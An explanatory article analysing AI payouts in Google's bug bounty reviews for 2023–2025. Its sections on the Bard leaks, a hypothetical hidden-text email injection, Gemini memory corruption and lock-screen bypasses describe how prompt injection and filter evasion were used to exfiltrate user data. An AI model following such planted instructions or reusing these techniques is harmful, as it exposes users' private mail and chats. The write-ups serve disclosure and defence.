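# AI payouts and statistics in Google's annual Vulnerability Reward Program reports, 2023 to 2025

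## How a report about an AI flaw becomes a figure in Google's review

Google's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) pays outside researchers who find and report security flaws in its products. It has run since November 2010 and has grown into several programmes with separate rules, covering Chrome, Android, Cloud, open-source software, the misuse of Google products (the Abuse VRP) and, since October 2025, AI. Every March, Google publishes a "Year in Review" post with the total paid in the previous year, the number of researchers paid, and highlights from the programmes.

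Google's rewards for reports of flaws in AI products such as the chatbot Gemini (Bard until early 2024) rose from tens of thousands of dollars in the 2023 review to about $890,000 in the 2025 review. The 2025 amount was roughly a twentieth of what Google paid researchers that year.

The AI figure covers flaws in AI products, no matter who or what found them. Google counts most flaws that people find with the help of AI elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* reports that a researcher, Brutecat, claims to have earned $500,000 by using AI to find flaws, a total that Google has not verified. Any of that money belongs in the AI figure only if it was paid for a flaw in an AI product.

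### From submission to payment

A researcher reports a flaw through a web form, describing it and linking to a short demonstration. Google's security engineers then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next, drawing on Google's internal records. The engineers rate the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the flaw, and pass anything that needs fixing to the product team as a "product bug". One report can produce several product bugs, but most produce none. Google merges bugs that turn out to have the same underlying cause.

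AI flaws go through some extra sorting. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google's staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check it for duplicates, file it under an attack technique and a type of impact, and assign it to an owner.

A promising find can still come to nothing at this stage. In *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025), two researchers extracted a 579-megabyte program from the sandbox (a sealed-off space for running code) in a preview version of Gemini. The program contained internal Google source code, but Google's security team had cleared that code for public exposure before launch. The researchers then suspected that one component might let them read files on Google's own infrastructure, but the security team checked and found that the sandbox could not reach it. They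 later found the leak they were looking for in internal files that describe how Google classifies user data.

A valid report does not always earn money. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and if the flaw would do little harm and attackers are unlikely to exploit it, that person gets public credit but no money. A panel sets the amount of each reward at its discretion. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allow the panel to treat one report as several bugs or pay a single reward for several closely related reports.

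### Reports received, valid reports, rewarded reports

There are therefore four things to count: reports received, valid reports, rewarded reports and money. Google switches between them, sometimes within one post. In the review for 2024, Google (2025) gives more than 150 AI "bug reports" received, more than 250 "valid bugs" for the Abuse VRP, and, for Cloud, over 400 reports triaged and over 200 unique vulnerabilities filed. AI reports went through the Abuse VRP that year, but the 150 cannot be treated as part of the 250, because it includes reports that turned out not to be valid.

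Averages can mislead in the same way. Google put AI rewards from those 150 reports at a little over $55,000 "so far". That works out to about $370 per report, but the average includes reports that earned nothing. Figures from the open-source programme give an idea of how much such reports can lower an average. According to heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, researchers submitted 192 open-source reports in 2025, and Google rewarded 62 of them with a total of just under $330,000. That is about $1,700 per submission and about $5,300 per rewarded report.

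Sources sometimes describe the same number differently. For an AI hacking event in Tokyo in 2025, Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists "70+ reports filed", while heise lists 70 *valid* reports.

Payout figures often come with phrases like "so far" and "to date" because rewards can lag behind reports. A report submitted in December can easily earn its reward the following year. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, their data for January to May 2025 were incomplete because Google had yet to evaluate many of the reports. Google warns that abuse reports can be especially slow, since engineers have to work out how a real attacker would behave and what would motivate one.

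### bugSWAT events

Some AI rewards come from bugSWAT, Google's invitation-only live hacking event, where researchers attack chosen products together over a short period. Sixteen bug hunters attended the Las Vegas event in August 2024, and 40 attended the one in Málaga that October.

Event participants get access and help that ordinary reporters do not. Carta and a colleague had early access to the next Gemini update and detailed documentation of its new features, and they could test ideas with members of Google's security team. One of those team members first suggested looking for data inside the sandbox. Event rewards therefore reflect a different kind of search from rewards earned at home with the public version. Wang and colleagues excluded all bugs from events and special grants from their analysis because Google often aims these at its top researchers, and the paper was about researchers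 in general.

Google reports bugSWAT rewards by event in its reviews, and one event can cover several kinds of product. The 2025 event in Mexico City covered AI, Android, Cloud and other targets, and Google gives a single total for all of them.

### What Google counts as an AI flaw

Google extended the VRP to generative AI on 26 October 2023. Richardson and Hansen (2023) argued in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that the technology raises concerns that traditional digital security does not, and that researchers needed new guidelines on what to look for. Google (2023) published criteria the same day covering five kinds of attack.

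| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks (inputs that make a model behave in unintended ways) | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects users; extraction of a model's initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in one's own session |
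| Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public items | Recovery of public or harmless items |
| Model manipulation (backdoors, poisoned training data) | Cases where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Cases without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation (inputs that reliably trigger a wrong output) | Misclassification by a security control that an attacker can exploit | Errors with no feasible path to harm |
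| Model theft | Exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact extraction, or models that are not confidential |

Researchers could also submit anything else that met the usual standard for a security or abuse flaw. Google excluded copyright complaints, issues it already knew about, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible.

Google based payments under the Abuse VRP on how much harm an attack could do and how likely it was. Under the rules from early 2025, it offered up to $13,337 when both were high, $1,337 when both were medium, and as little as $100 below that.

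Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the separate AI VRP, with a single set of rules for AI flaws, in *How we're securing the AI frontier* on 6 October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google defines an AI flaw as one where interaction with a large language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of the problem. An ordinary login bug on Gemini's website would therefore not qualify.

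The 2023 headings mostly described techniques. The new ones mostly describe damage. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that:

- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- enable convincing phishing on Google-branded sites
- steal model parameters
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment
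- extract other data
- switch on server-side features without authorisation
- cause a lasting denial of service

The first of these earns the highest reward. An example from heise's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* is a doctored Google Calendar entry that gets the AI to open someone's smart shutters or switch the lights on and off.

The amount then depends on the product. Google's "flagship" tier covers the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The "standard" tier covers AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the other Workspace applications, and most remaining AI integrations are in a third tier. According to SecurityWeek, the top base reward for a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data is $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. A flaw that leaks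 sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third.

Multipliers can raise the top reward to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google uses the same multipliers in its other programmes. In the main VRP, Google multiplies the base reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, which must include a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix, and by 0.5 for a poor one. heise also mentions a novelty bonus.

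### One report, worked through

Suppose that a researcher sends an email with a line of white text on a white background. The recipient, who sees nothing odd, asks Gemini to summarise the inbox. Gemini takes the hidden line for an instruction, finds another message and sends its contents to the researcher's address. This is indirect prompt injection: the attacker never addresses the AI system, and instead plants instructions in something that it will read. (Google allows tests only on one's own accounts, so in practice the researcher plays both parts.)

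If the demonstration works and nobody has reported the flaw before, the flaw counts as a leak of sensitive data from a flagship product, with a base reward of up to $15,000. The main VRP's quality multipliers raise that maximum to $22,500 for an exceptional report or cut it to $7,500 for a poor one. If the panel instead decides that sending mail without permission is an unauthorised action on the victim's account, the maximum rises to $20,000, or $30,000 for an exceptional report. Google has promised that a unified panel will pay the higher amount where its abuse and security tables differ. Under the old Abuse VRP grid, the same report would normally have earned at most $13,337, or between $3,133.70 and $5,000 if the panel had judged the attack damaging but only moderately likely.

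At the base rate, this report adds one each to the counts of reports received, valid reports and rewarded reports, and $15,000 to total AI payouts. If a second researcher reports the same flaw a day later, that report adds only to the count of reports received.

Rewards vary considerably even for similar attacks. In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, Behi describes two. In one, a malicious email corrupted the memory where Gemini stores a user's preferences, and Google paid $1,337. In the other, instructions in a task on Jira, a project-tracking service, wiped the saved memory of Gemini Enterprise when the victim asked for a summary of open tasks, and Google paid $15,000. Both would count equally in a total of AI reports.

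### Why jailbreaks earn nothing

Google does not pay for reports of jailbreaks, direct prompt injection or alignment problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its maker has forbidden. In direct prompt injection, users type adversarial instructions into their own session. An alignment problem occurs when a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

Some press coverage is slightly imprecise about which prompt injections are in scope. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both describe "prompt injections" as out of scope without qualification, which cannot be right for indirect ones. heise lists injections invisible to the victim among the qualifying bugs. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, names indirect prompt injection as a cause of the data leaks and rogue actions the programme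 is meant to catch. The exclusion applies to attacks that only produce bad content.

Google says a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn also argue that the feedback button inside each product records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need for a diagnosis, and that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model.

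*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay, argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. It notes that Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new techniques that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and that OpenAI offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Both companies vet participants, and OpenAI's general safety bounty also excludes forbidden content. Still, these schemes weaken Google's case somewhat. The practical argument is a good reason to send jailbreaks through the feedback button, but it does not justify paying the sender nothing. Rivals do pay, at least where they can define the target narrowly.

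Google's AI totals therefore don't reflect how easily Gemini produces forbidden content. The totals would not change if jailbreaks became much more common or nearly disappeared.

### Where the money appears

The Abuse VRP covered AI flaws from October 2023 to October 2025. But in its review for 2024, Google put generative AI under its own heading, separate from the Abuse VRP, and did not state whether the Abuse VRP total of more than $290,000 included the AI rewards.

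The AI VRP existed for less than three months of 2025, so its rewards are only part of what Google paid for AI flaws that year. heise reports the two amounts separately, but SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of the year's AI rewards to the AI VRP and describes the Abuse VRP's remaining $482,000 as non-AI rewards. A comparison of the Abuse VRP's 2024 and 2025 totals may therefore involve one figure that includes AI rewards and one that doesn't.

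Some AI flaws fall under programmes other than the AI VRP. In 2025 Google added reward categories for AI features to the Chrome programme, and SecurityWeek, in its account of the Android programme, reports rewards for weaknesses in the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Both programmes have their own totals.

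## What the 2023 and 2024 reviews report about AI

The two-paragraph section on generative AI in the 2023 review, Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), gives one dollar amount. In 2023, Google held a bugSWAT live hacking event on products that use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Bard. The event produced 35 reports, "totaling more than $87,000". Google does not say whether all 35 reports earned money. It also gives no figure for AI flaws reported outside the event, so its AI rewards for the whole year may have been higher. The sum was comparable to the $70,000 that researchers earned for more than 20 critical vulnerabilities at another live hacking event that year, on Google's software for watches and cars.

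Google names two write-ups as examples of what the event uncovered, and credits the researchers by first name only. "Johann, Joseph, and Kai" are Johann Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, whose full names appear in Singh's *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*. Rehberger described their finding in *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on the personal blog Embrace The Red. "Roni, Justin, and Joseph" are Roni Carta, Justin Gardner and Thacker. Carta (2024) recounts their work in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*.

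The 2024 review also covers AI reports submitted through the normal channel. In what it calls "an exciting first year of AI bug bounties", Google says it received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000 in rewards "so far", with one in six reports "leading to key improvements". One in six of 150 is 25 reports. Google doesn't define a key improvement, which could be anything from a fix for a single bug to a new safeguard across a whole product. It also doesn't publish how many reports earned a reward, which may be more or fewer than 25.

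### When the "first year" was

Google gives no dates for this first year. It most likely began on 26 October 2023, when Google published its criteria for AI flaws, and ended in late October 2024. If so, the 150 reports include some from the last weeks of 2023, and neither review covers reports from the last weeks of 2024.

Press accounts use other dates. Hale, in *Google bug bounty payments hit nearly $12 million in 2024*, calls 2024 the "first full year" of AI bug bounties, which would mean the figure covers the calendar year. MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024* puts the programme's first anniversary in December 2024, which doesn't fit an October launch, and also assigns the reports and rewards to 2024. Neither article cites a source for its dates.

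October to October is the more literal reading. But Google may have used "first year" loosely, since most of the review's other figures are for calendar 2024. The words "so far" also mean the $55,000 could include rewards that Google paid in early 2025, shortly before it published the review.

### One event in two reviews

After the first-year figures, Google writes that it "also ran a bugSWAT live-hacking event targeting LLM products", with 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards, and gives the same two write-ups as examples. This repeats the entry from the 2023 review almost word for word, but leaves out the researchers' first names and the words "last year". Without "last year", readers will assume that the event took place in 2024.

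The competition took place between June and September 2023. Carta writes that Thacker and Gardner applied in June for one of fewer than 20 places, and that the hacking started that month. In August, during the Def Con security conference, Google's bug bounty team spent a day with four of the hackers in a Las Vegas hotel suite. The engineers answered questions and checked ideas against the source code. Google then extended the competition until the end of September. Carta also dates the competition to 2023 in an account of a later event.

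Google first published the figures of 35 reports and $87,000 on 12 March 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Paid $10m in Bug Bounties to Security Researchers in 2023* repeated them as figures for 2023. The two bugSWATs that Google lists for 2024 took place later, in August and October, so the dates alone rule them out as the source of these figures.

Adding the $87,000 to the $55,000 gives $142,000, but using that sum as Google's AI total for 2024 alongside the 2023 review's figures for 2023 would count the event twice. A news article on CISO2CISO, a site that republishes security news, could lead readers to make this mistake because it reports the $55,000 and then "$87,000 more in rewards" from the live event. Arghire's *Google Paid Out $12 Million via Bug Bounty Programs in 2024* makes a different mistake by including the $87,000 in the $370,000 that Google paid at its two events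 in 2024.

The $142,000 is still useful as a running total from June 2023 to the end of the first year, though the end date is unclear. The two amounts almost certainly don't overlap, because the event ended before Google published its criteria. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's AI rewards had passed $430,000 by October 2025, so at least about two-thirds of the $430,000 came from rewards not included in the $142,000.

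Some of Google's 2024 payments for AI flaws may have come from that year's events. Carta and Gardner returned to Las Vegas in August 2024 and won the award for most valuable hacker with a finding in Gemini. Google doesn't mention this in the AI section of its 2024 review, and it doesn't break down the $370,000 by product. The $55,000 is therefore a poor estimate of everything Google paid for AI flaws in 2024. If that figure leaves out event rewards, as the 2023 entry suggests, the real amount was higher.

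Google has not been consistent about the 2023 event. In its 2025 review, it describes an April 2025 bugSWAT in Tokyo as its first dedicated to AI.

### How the Bard leaks worked

The flaw in Rehberger, Thacker and Greshake's write-up is nearly the same as the most valuable one in Carta and Gardner's, and the two teams found them separately.

In September 2023, Google released Bard Extensions, which let the chatbot read a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Thacker messaged Carta about it 20 minutes after the announcement. According to Singh, Rehberger's team had a working attack in less than a day.

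Both teams used Bard's ability to put images in its answers. To display an image, a browser automatically contacts the web address where the image is stored, and that address can also carry text. So if an attacker can get Bard to write private text into the address of an "image" on the attacker's server, the victim's browser sends that text there as soon as the answer appears, without the victim clicking on anything.

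Google's defence against this was a content security policy on Bard's web page, which listed the sites from which the browser could load images. The list was mostly limited to Google's own domains, but outsiders can host content on some of them. Rehberger used Apps Script, a Google service for running small programs. His program ran at a Google address, so the browser allowed the request, and the program saved the data it received to a document that the attacker could read.

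Carta and Gardner set up a server on Google Cloud, because Google Cloud addresses were also on the list. Bard then began refusing any request that mentioned the server's domain. Gardner knew of a page on google.com that forwarded the browser to another site. The two went through that page and disguised part of the address, which got them past both the filter and the policy.

The teams differed in what the attacker controlled. Embrace The Red's version used indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into a Google Doc and shares it with the victim, whose consent isn't needed. When the victim brings the document into a conversation with Bard, Bard follows the instructions and leaks the beginning of the conversation. Rehberger needed ten attempts at the wording and had to include examples of where the stolen text should go, which other chatbots had not required.

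Carta and Gardner extracted the text of the latest email in an inbox, which is arguably worse than extracting the start of a chat. However, they typed their instructions directly into Bard. This showed that Bard could send private email to an outside server, but not how an attacker would get the instructions into someone else's session. Rehberger used a shared document to do that, and Carta acknowledges that Rehberger's attack "goes a little bit further".

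Google paid Carta and Gardner $20,000 for the email leak, plus $1,337 for third place in a contest for the coolest bug of the event. The $20,000 was well above the $13,337 maximum in the Abuse VRP's rules of early 2025. Rehberger gives no reward amount for the document attack. Google normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, and neither team makes clear which of them reported first.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023 and asked about its status on 19 October, when Google confirmed the fix. Bard still displayed images and the content security policy hadn't changed, so Rehberger inferred that Google had added a filter to stop Bard from putting data into image addresses. Carta doesn't describe a separate fix for the email version, but such a filter would probably have blocked that version too.

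A filter like that blocks data from being sent out but doesn't fix the cause, since Bard could still treat text in a document as an instruction from its user. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, considers such attacks inevitable whenever a system can access private data and is exposed to untrusted input. Google has since added more protections against sending data out. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, on three later flaws in Gemini, describes restrictions on images and links, shortened responses when the output looks suspicious, and refusals in some cases. Tenable's researchers responded by looking for a way to send data out through Gemini's tools instead.

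### Ordinary web flaws in the AI figures

Google lists "We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000" among the issues that the event uncovered, but the $50,000 is the total that Carta, Gardner and Thacker earned at the event, not the reward for a single bug. It was more than half of the roughly $87,000 that Google reported for the event, and the three took the top three places. Carta describes four flaws, and only the email leak depends on how a language model handles instructions.

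Thacker had found another of the four before the day in Las Vegas. Bard had a new feature that described pictures users uploaded. Each upload had its own file path, and Bard didn't check that the path in a request belonged to the person making it. Someone who substituted the path of another user's picture would get a description of that picture, including any text in it, such as revenue figures or email addresses. The demonstration copied the path from one account to another, so a real attacker would first have needed a way to get the victim's path.

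The remaining two flaws were in the Google Cloud Console, the website where customers manage their cloud services. The event included it because Google had just added AI features to it. Requests from the console carried a signature that let Google's servers detect tampering. The signature couldn't cover itself, so Carta and Thacker were able to add extra copies of it to a request, and the server appeared to check every copy. The server took 0.9 seconds to reply to a request with ten copies and 109 seconds to reply to one with a million, which they tried only after Google gave permission. An attacker could have used this to slow the service down, although Carta doubted that it would take Google offline.

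They found the last flaw when Thacker asked whether an outsider could forge the signatures. An engineer checked the code and found the secret key written directly into it. The key was an ordinary sentence, when it should have been random. The engineers thought no outsider could have guessed it, so they debated in front of the hackers whether the question deserved a reward, and decided that it did.

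| Flaw | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bard sends the text of an email to an outside server | Specific to language models | $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus |
| Bard describes another user's picture | Missing access check in an AI feature | Amount not given |
| Repeated signatures slow down the Cloud Console | Ordinary web flaw | $1,000, plus a $5,000 bonus |
| Signing key written into the source code | Ordinary web flaw | $1,000 |

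The amounts Carta gives total $28,337, including $7,000 for the two flaws in the Cloud Console. The remaining $21,337 must cover the picture flaw, a third "coolest bug" bonus and anything else the three reported.

The $87,000 in the 2023 review includes at least $7,000 for flaws unrelated to how AI works. This was consistent with the criteria Google published a month after the event, which covered "traditional security vulnerabilities as well as risks specific to AI systems". Under the narrower definition Google adopted in October 2025, the two console flaws would not count as AI flaws. The picture flaw is harder to classify, because failing to check who owns a file is an old mistake in web development, but the attacker saw the picture only through Bard's description of it.

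The prize-winning Gemini finding of 2024 was mostly an ordinary flaw too. Carta and Gardner tried prompt injection to get Gemini to run their code with more privileges, and it sometimes seemed to work. But the leak they reported came from an automated step in Google's build process, which had added confidential internal files to a program that didn't need them. Breaking out of the sandbox where that program ran, another traditional kind of attack, could have earned them $100,000, nearly twice what Google reported paying for AI flaws in the first year of its AI bug bounties.

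## What the 2025 review reports about AI

In March 2026, Google published a short version of its 2025 review for a general audience and an extended version on its Security Engineering blog, with a report on each programme. In the short version, Google announces the AI VRP and new reward categories for AI features in Chrome, and gives results for two bugSWAT events that covered AI, in Tokyo and Mexico City. That version doesn't include a total for AI rewards, or an amount for the AI VRP or for AI flaws in Chrome.

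The total of about $890,000 almost certainly comes from the extended version. News outlets have repeated it but disagree about what it covers. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* also quotes Google as saying it created a separate programme because generative AI needs "specialized research distinct from traditional vulnerabilities".

The short 2025 review doesn't name anyone who earned a reward for an AI flaw, and neither do press accounts of the extended review. Google had credited the 2023 AI researchers by first name and pointed readers to their write-ups. SecurityWeek cites Google's leaderboard for a top researcher who earned $811,000, but it doesn't name the researcher, and the figure appears in a passage about Chrome.

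### The Tokyo event

In April 2025, Google held a bugSWAT in Tokyo that it calls its first dedicated to AI. Researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, nearly three times the $142,000 that Google had reported paying for AI flaws until then.

The average was about $5,700 per report, compared with about $2,500 at the 2023 event. It was also above the Abuse VRP's usual reward range at the time for a damaging attack of moderate likelihood. Google doesn't explain the high average. Many of the reports may have been serious, or Google may have added bonuses, as it did in 2023.

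### Does the $890,000 cover one year?

heise states plainly that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025. TechRepublic includes the sum in the $17.1 million that Google paid that year, and SecurityWeek lists it beside the annual totals of other programmes. Only TechRadar leaves room for doubt. It writes that the AI VRP has paid $350,000, "bringing the total AI-related payouts to $890,000", which could mean a running total since 2023.

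Google's other published amounts allow a rough check:

| | If $890,000 covers 2025 only | If it covers all years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 live event | – | $87,000 |
| First year of AI bug bounties | – | $55,000 |
| Tokyo event | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| AI VRP | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Sum | $750,000 | $892,000 |
| Left for all other AI rewards | $140,000 | Nothing |

The sum of $892,000 is probably close to $890,000 by coincidence, although the match looks like proof of a running total. A running total would leave no money for ordinary AI reports between the end of the "first year" and October 2025, or for AI flaws at the 2024 events, such as Carta and Gardner's finding in Gemini.

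If the $890,000 covers only 2025, $140,000 remains for about nine months of ordinary reports and for any AI flaws from other events that Google didn't record under the AI VRP. That is plausible, since ordinary reports earned $55,000 in the first year. This calculation assumes that Google counts event rewards in its AI total, but the result agrees with most press accounts, so the figure most likely covers 2025 alone.

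The outlets also disagree about the AI VRP's share of the total. TechRadar and TechRepublic give $350,000, while heise gives $390,000. The lower figure is more likely to be correct because two outlets report it, although TechRepublic published three months later and may have relied on earlier coverage. heise could easily have made a mistake, since $390,000 differs from $890,000 by one digit.

SecurityWeek is wrong to attribute the full $890,000 to the AI VRP if the total includes the Tokyo event, which took place almost six months before the programme existed. Google may have grouped all AI rewards under one heading in the extended review, whichever programme paid them, and a journalist could easily have mistaken that heading for the programme's name. Such a grouping would also explain why SecurityWeek calls the Abuse VRP's $482,000 "non-AI rewards".

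### The $430,000 that doesn't fit

When Google launched the AI VRP on 6 October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that Google's programmes had "already paid out over $430,000 for AI-related issues". They didn't say when the count began. Infosecurity Magazine reports the figure as the total since Google created the Abuse VRP, which would make it all that Google had paid for AI flaws under that programme.

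This is hard to reconcile with the review. If the AI VRP paid $350,000 of the $890,000, the other $540,000 should mostly date from January to early October 2025. That is $110,000 more than Google said it had paid for AI flaws in all years up to the launch.

If the $430,000 includes the $142,000 from the 2023 event and the first year, only $288,000 would remain for 2025, and the gap would grow to $252,000. Using heise's figure for the AI VRP would shrink each gap by $40,000 without closing it.

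The figures still don't match if the $890,000 is a running total. The $540,000 would then cover everything from 2023 to the launch, and it would exceed the $430,000 by $110,000.

The $430,000 conflicts with Google's event figures even without the $890,000. Payouts for the 2023 event, the first year and Tokyo total $542,000, all for work that researchers did before October 2025. Excluding the 2023 event, which predates Google's criteria for AI flaws, the total is still $455,000. The $430,000 is therefore probably too low, or covers less than it seems to.

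Google has not confirmed any of the several possible explanations. The simplest is that the $430,000 figure was already out of date when Google published it. If staff compiled it in spring 2025, before the panel had decided all the Tokyo rewards, it could easily have been $110,000 too low.

Google may also have left some event bonuses out of the count. It probably did not leave out all event rewards while including them in the $890,000, because the $430,000 would then consist entirely of ordinary rewards, about $375,000 of it from after the first year. Adding Tokyo and the AI VRP to that $375,000 gives more than $1.1 million, far above the review's $890,000 total.

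Late awards could account for part of the gap. For example, if a researcher reported a flaw in August 2025 and Google paid for it in November, the payment came too late to be included in the $430,000. If Google booked it to the Abuse VRP, which received the report, it wouldn't be in the AI VRP's $350,000 either, but it would still belong in the year's AI total.

### How the Mexico City total grew

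Late awards added to the total for the bugSWAT in Mexico City, which Google held in early October 2025 as part of its ESCAL8 security conference. Soon afterwards, Arghire reported in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* that 38 bug hunters had submitted 107 reports over three days, and put the rewards at $458,000. In the March review, Google gives the same number of reports but puts the rewards at $566,000 "to date".

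The total had grown by $108,000, or almost a quarter, with no additional reports. Google must have rewarded reports that were still under review in October, or raised some of its earlier awards.

If the Tokyo total grew at the same rate, it would have started at about $324,000. Adding the first year's $55,000 gives $379,000, and other AI reports could account for the remaining $50,000 or so. The $430,000 figure could therefore be correct if the count began in October 2023 and ended soon after Tokyo. This is only an illustration, because Google hasn't published an earlier total for Tokyo.

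Google gives a single total of $566,000 for all of the Mexico City event's targets, so the amount that went to AI is unknown. The AI VRP launched at around the same time, and its $350,000 may include AI rewards from the event. If a third of the event total went to AI, for example, that would be about $189,000, or more than half of the AI VRP's payouts. The programme's first months may therefore not reflect what it pays when there is no event.

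Google paid $380,000 for 77 reports at the Las Vegas bugSWAT in August 2025, but its short review doesn't list the event's targets, so it is similarly unclear whether any of that money was for AI reports. Any AI rewards from the event would have to fit within the $140,000 left over in the table above.

### Gemini on locked Android phones

Rewards for flaws in Gemini on Android phones are the clearest candidates for AI rewards that Google counted under other programmes. heise reports that researchers found logic errors in how Gemini works on these phones, including one that let them bypass the lock screen. A logic error is a mistake in what a program allows, such as a missing check. Google has made Android's memory harder to corrupt, so attackers now depend more on logic errors, and adding an AI assistant gives them more places to look for these.

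Neither heise nor SecurityWeek identifies the lock-screen flaw or its finder. Two researchers have published accounts of similar flaws that Google paid them for. Either flaw could be the one Google meant, but nothing confirms it.

*Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini*, published by the security company Payatu, describes the more serious of the two. The researcher reported it on 20 March 2025 and reproduced it on a Pixel and a Samsung phone. On the Pixel, holding down the power button opened Gemini over the lock screen. On the Samsung phone, the researcher also had to exploit a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. Switching quickly between two keys in Samsung's own assistant made Gemini appear before the phone had checked the lock.

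The researcher then typed a message and interrupted Gemini's answer. Buttons that should have stayed inactive then began to work. Pressing certain pairs of them together gave access to the owner's Google accounts and entire Gemini chat history. The researcher could also draft emails, start a camera session, control smart home appliances, and change a setting so that Gemini would make calls and send messages while the phone was locked.

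Google accepted the report by April and paid a reward, which the researcher calls "generous" without giving the amount. Google was still working on fixes when the researcher published the flaw on 10 September.

An attacker could exploit the other flaw with only a link. *android leak* (ndevtk, 2025) describes typing the address of a Discord chat into Gemini on a locked phone, selecting the text and tapping "open". This exposed content from the Discord app, including private messages. Another researcher later showed that an attacker could use the same flaw to install apps from Google Play.

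Google paid for this report too, but ndevtk suspects it did so by accident. ndevtk thinks staff wrongly treated the report as a trust and safety issue and didn't base the reward on the Android programme's table. The report may also have duplicated an earlier one, which would normally have ruled out a reward. Payatu's researcher also dealt with Google's trust and safety and abuse teams, as well as with product security.

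It is therefore unclear which total includes these rewards. If Google treated the reports as AI issues under the Abuse VRP, the money is in the $890,000. If it treated them as ordinary abuse, the money is in the $482,000 of non-AI rewards. If the Android programme paid, the money is in that programme's $2.9 million. ndevtk used Gemini as little more than a text box, and Payatu's researcher exploited faulty buttons, so neither flaw depends on how a language model interprets text. The definition Google adopted in October 2025 would probably exclude both from the AI figure for that reason.

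Researchers were still finding ways around the lock screen in 2026. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (July 2026) reports that typing "@WhatsApp" into Gemini on a locked phone connects Gemini to WhatsApp without a PIN, even if the owner has blocked that connection. Google told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew about the bug, that the bug also affected phones other than Pixels, and that a fix would arrive that week.

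Privacy Guides also reports a bypass through Deep Research, a Gemini feature that compiles long reports. Someone with brief access to a locked phone can use the bypass to switch Google accounts and change security settings, much as Payatu's researcher did more than a year earlier.

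## How much of Google's bounty spending went to AI

Flaws in AI products accounted for about 5% of Google's bounty rewards in 2025, up from less than 1% in both 2023 and 2024. The totals and researcher counts below come from heise.

| Year | Total rewards | Researchers paid | AI rewards | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10.0 million | 632 | $87,000 | 87,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.9% |
| 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | $55,000 | 55,000 ÷ 11,800,000 = 0.5% |
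| 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | $890,000 | 890,000 ÷ 17,100,000 = 5.2% |

The 2023 amount covers only a live hacking event, and the 2024 amount covers only ordinary reports, so the lower 2024 amount may not mean that AI payouts fell.

Wrongly counting the 2023 event in 2024 would put that year's AI payouts at $142,000, or 1.2% of bounty spending. Even then, AI's share would have more than quadrupled in 2025.

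If the $890,000 is a running total since 2023, subtracting the earlier $142,000 leaves $748,000 for 2025, or about 4.4% of the year's rewards. The Tokyo event and the AI VRP together paid about the same amount, so 4.4% is a reasonable lower bound. A second estimate, $638,000 or 3.7%, is probably too low because it is less than Tokyo and the AI VRP paid together. It takes the $430,000 that Google had paid by October 2025, adds the AI VRP's $350,000 and subtracts the $142,000. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) counts the $430,000 from the start of Google's AI bounties.

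The uncertainty has less effect on AI's share of the three-year total. AI rewards were 2.7% of the $38.9 million if the $890,000 covers only 2025, and 2.3% if it covers all three years.

### What drove the increase in 2025

Google paid $5.3 million more in 2025 than in 2024. AI rewards rose by $835,000, from $55,000 to $890,000, which is 16% of the increase, or 13% if the $890,000 is a running total. Both percentages are probably somewhat high, because the $55,000 seems to leave out AI rewards from 2024 events. Excluding AI rewards, Google's spending grew by 38%.

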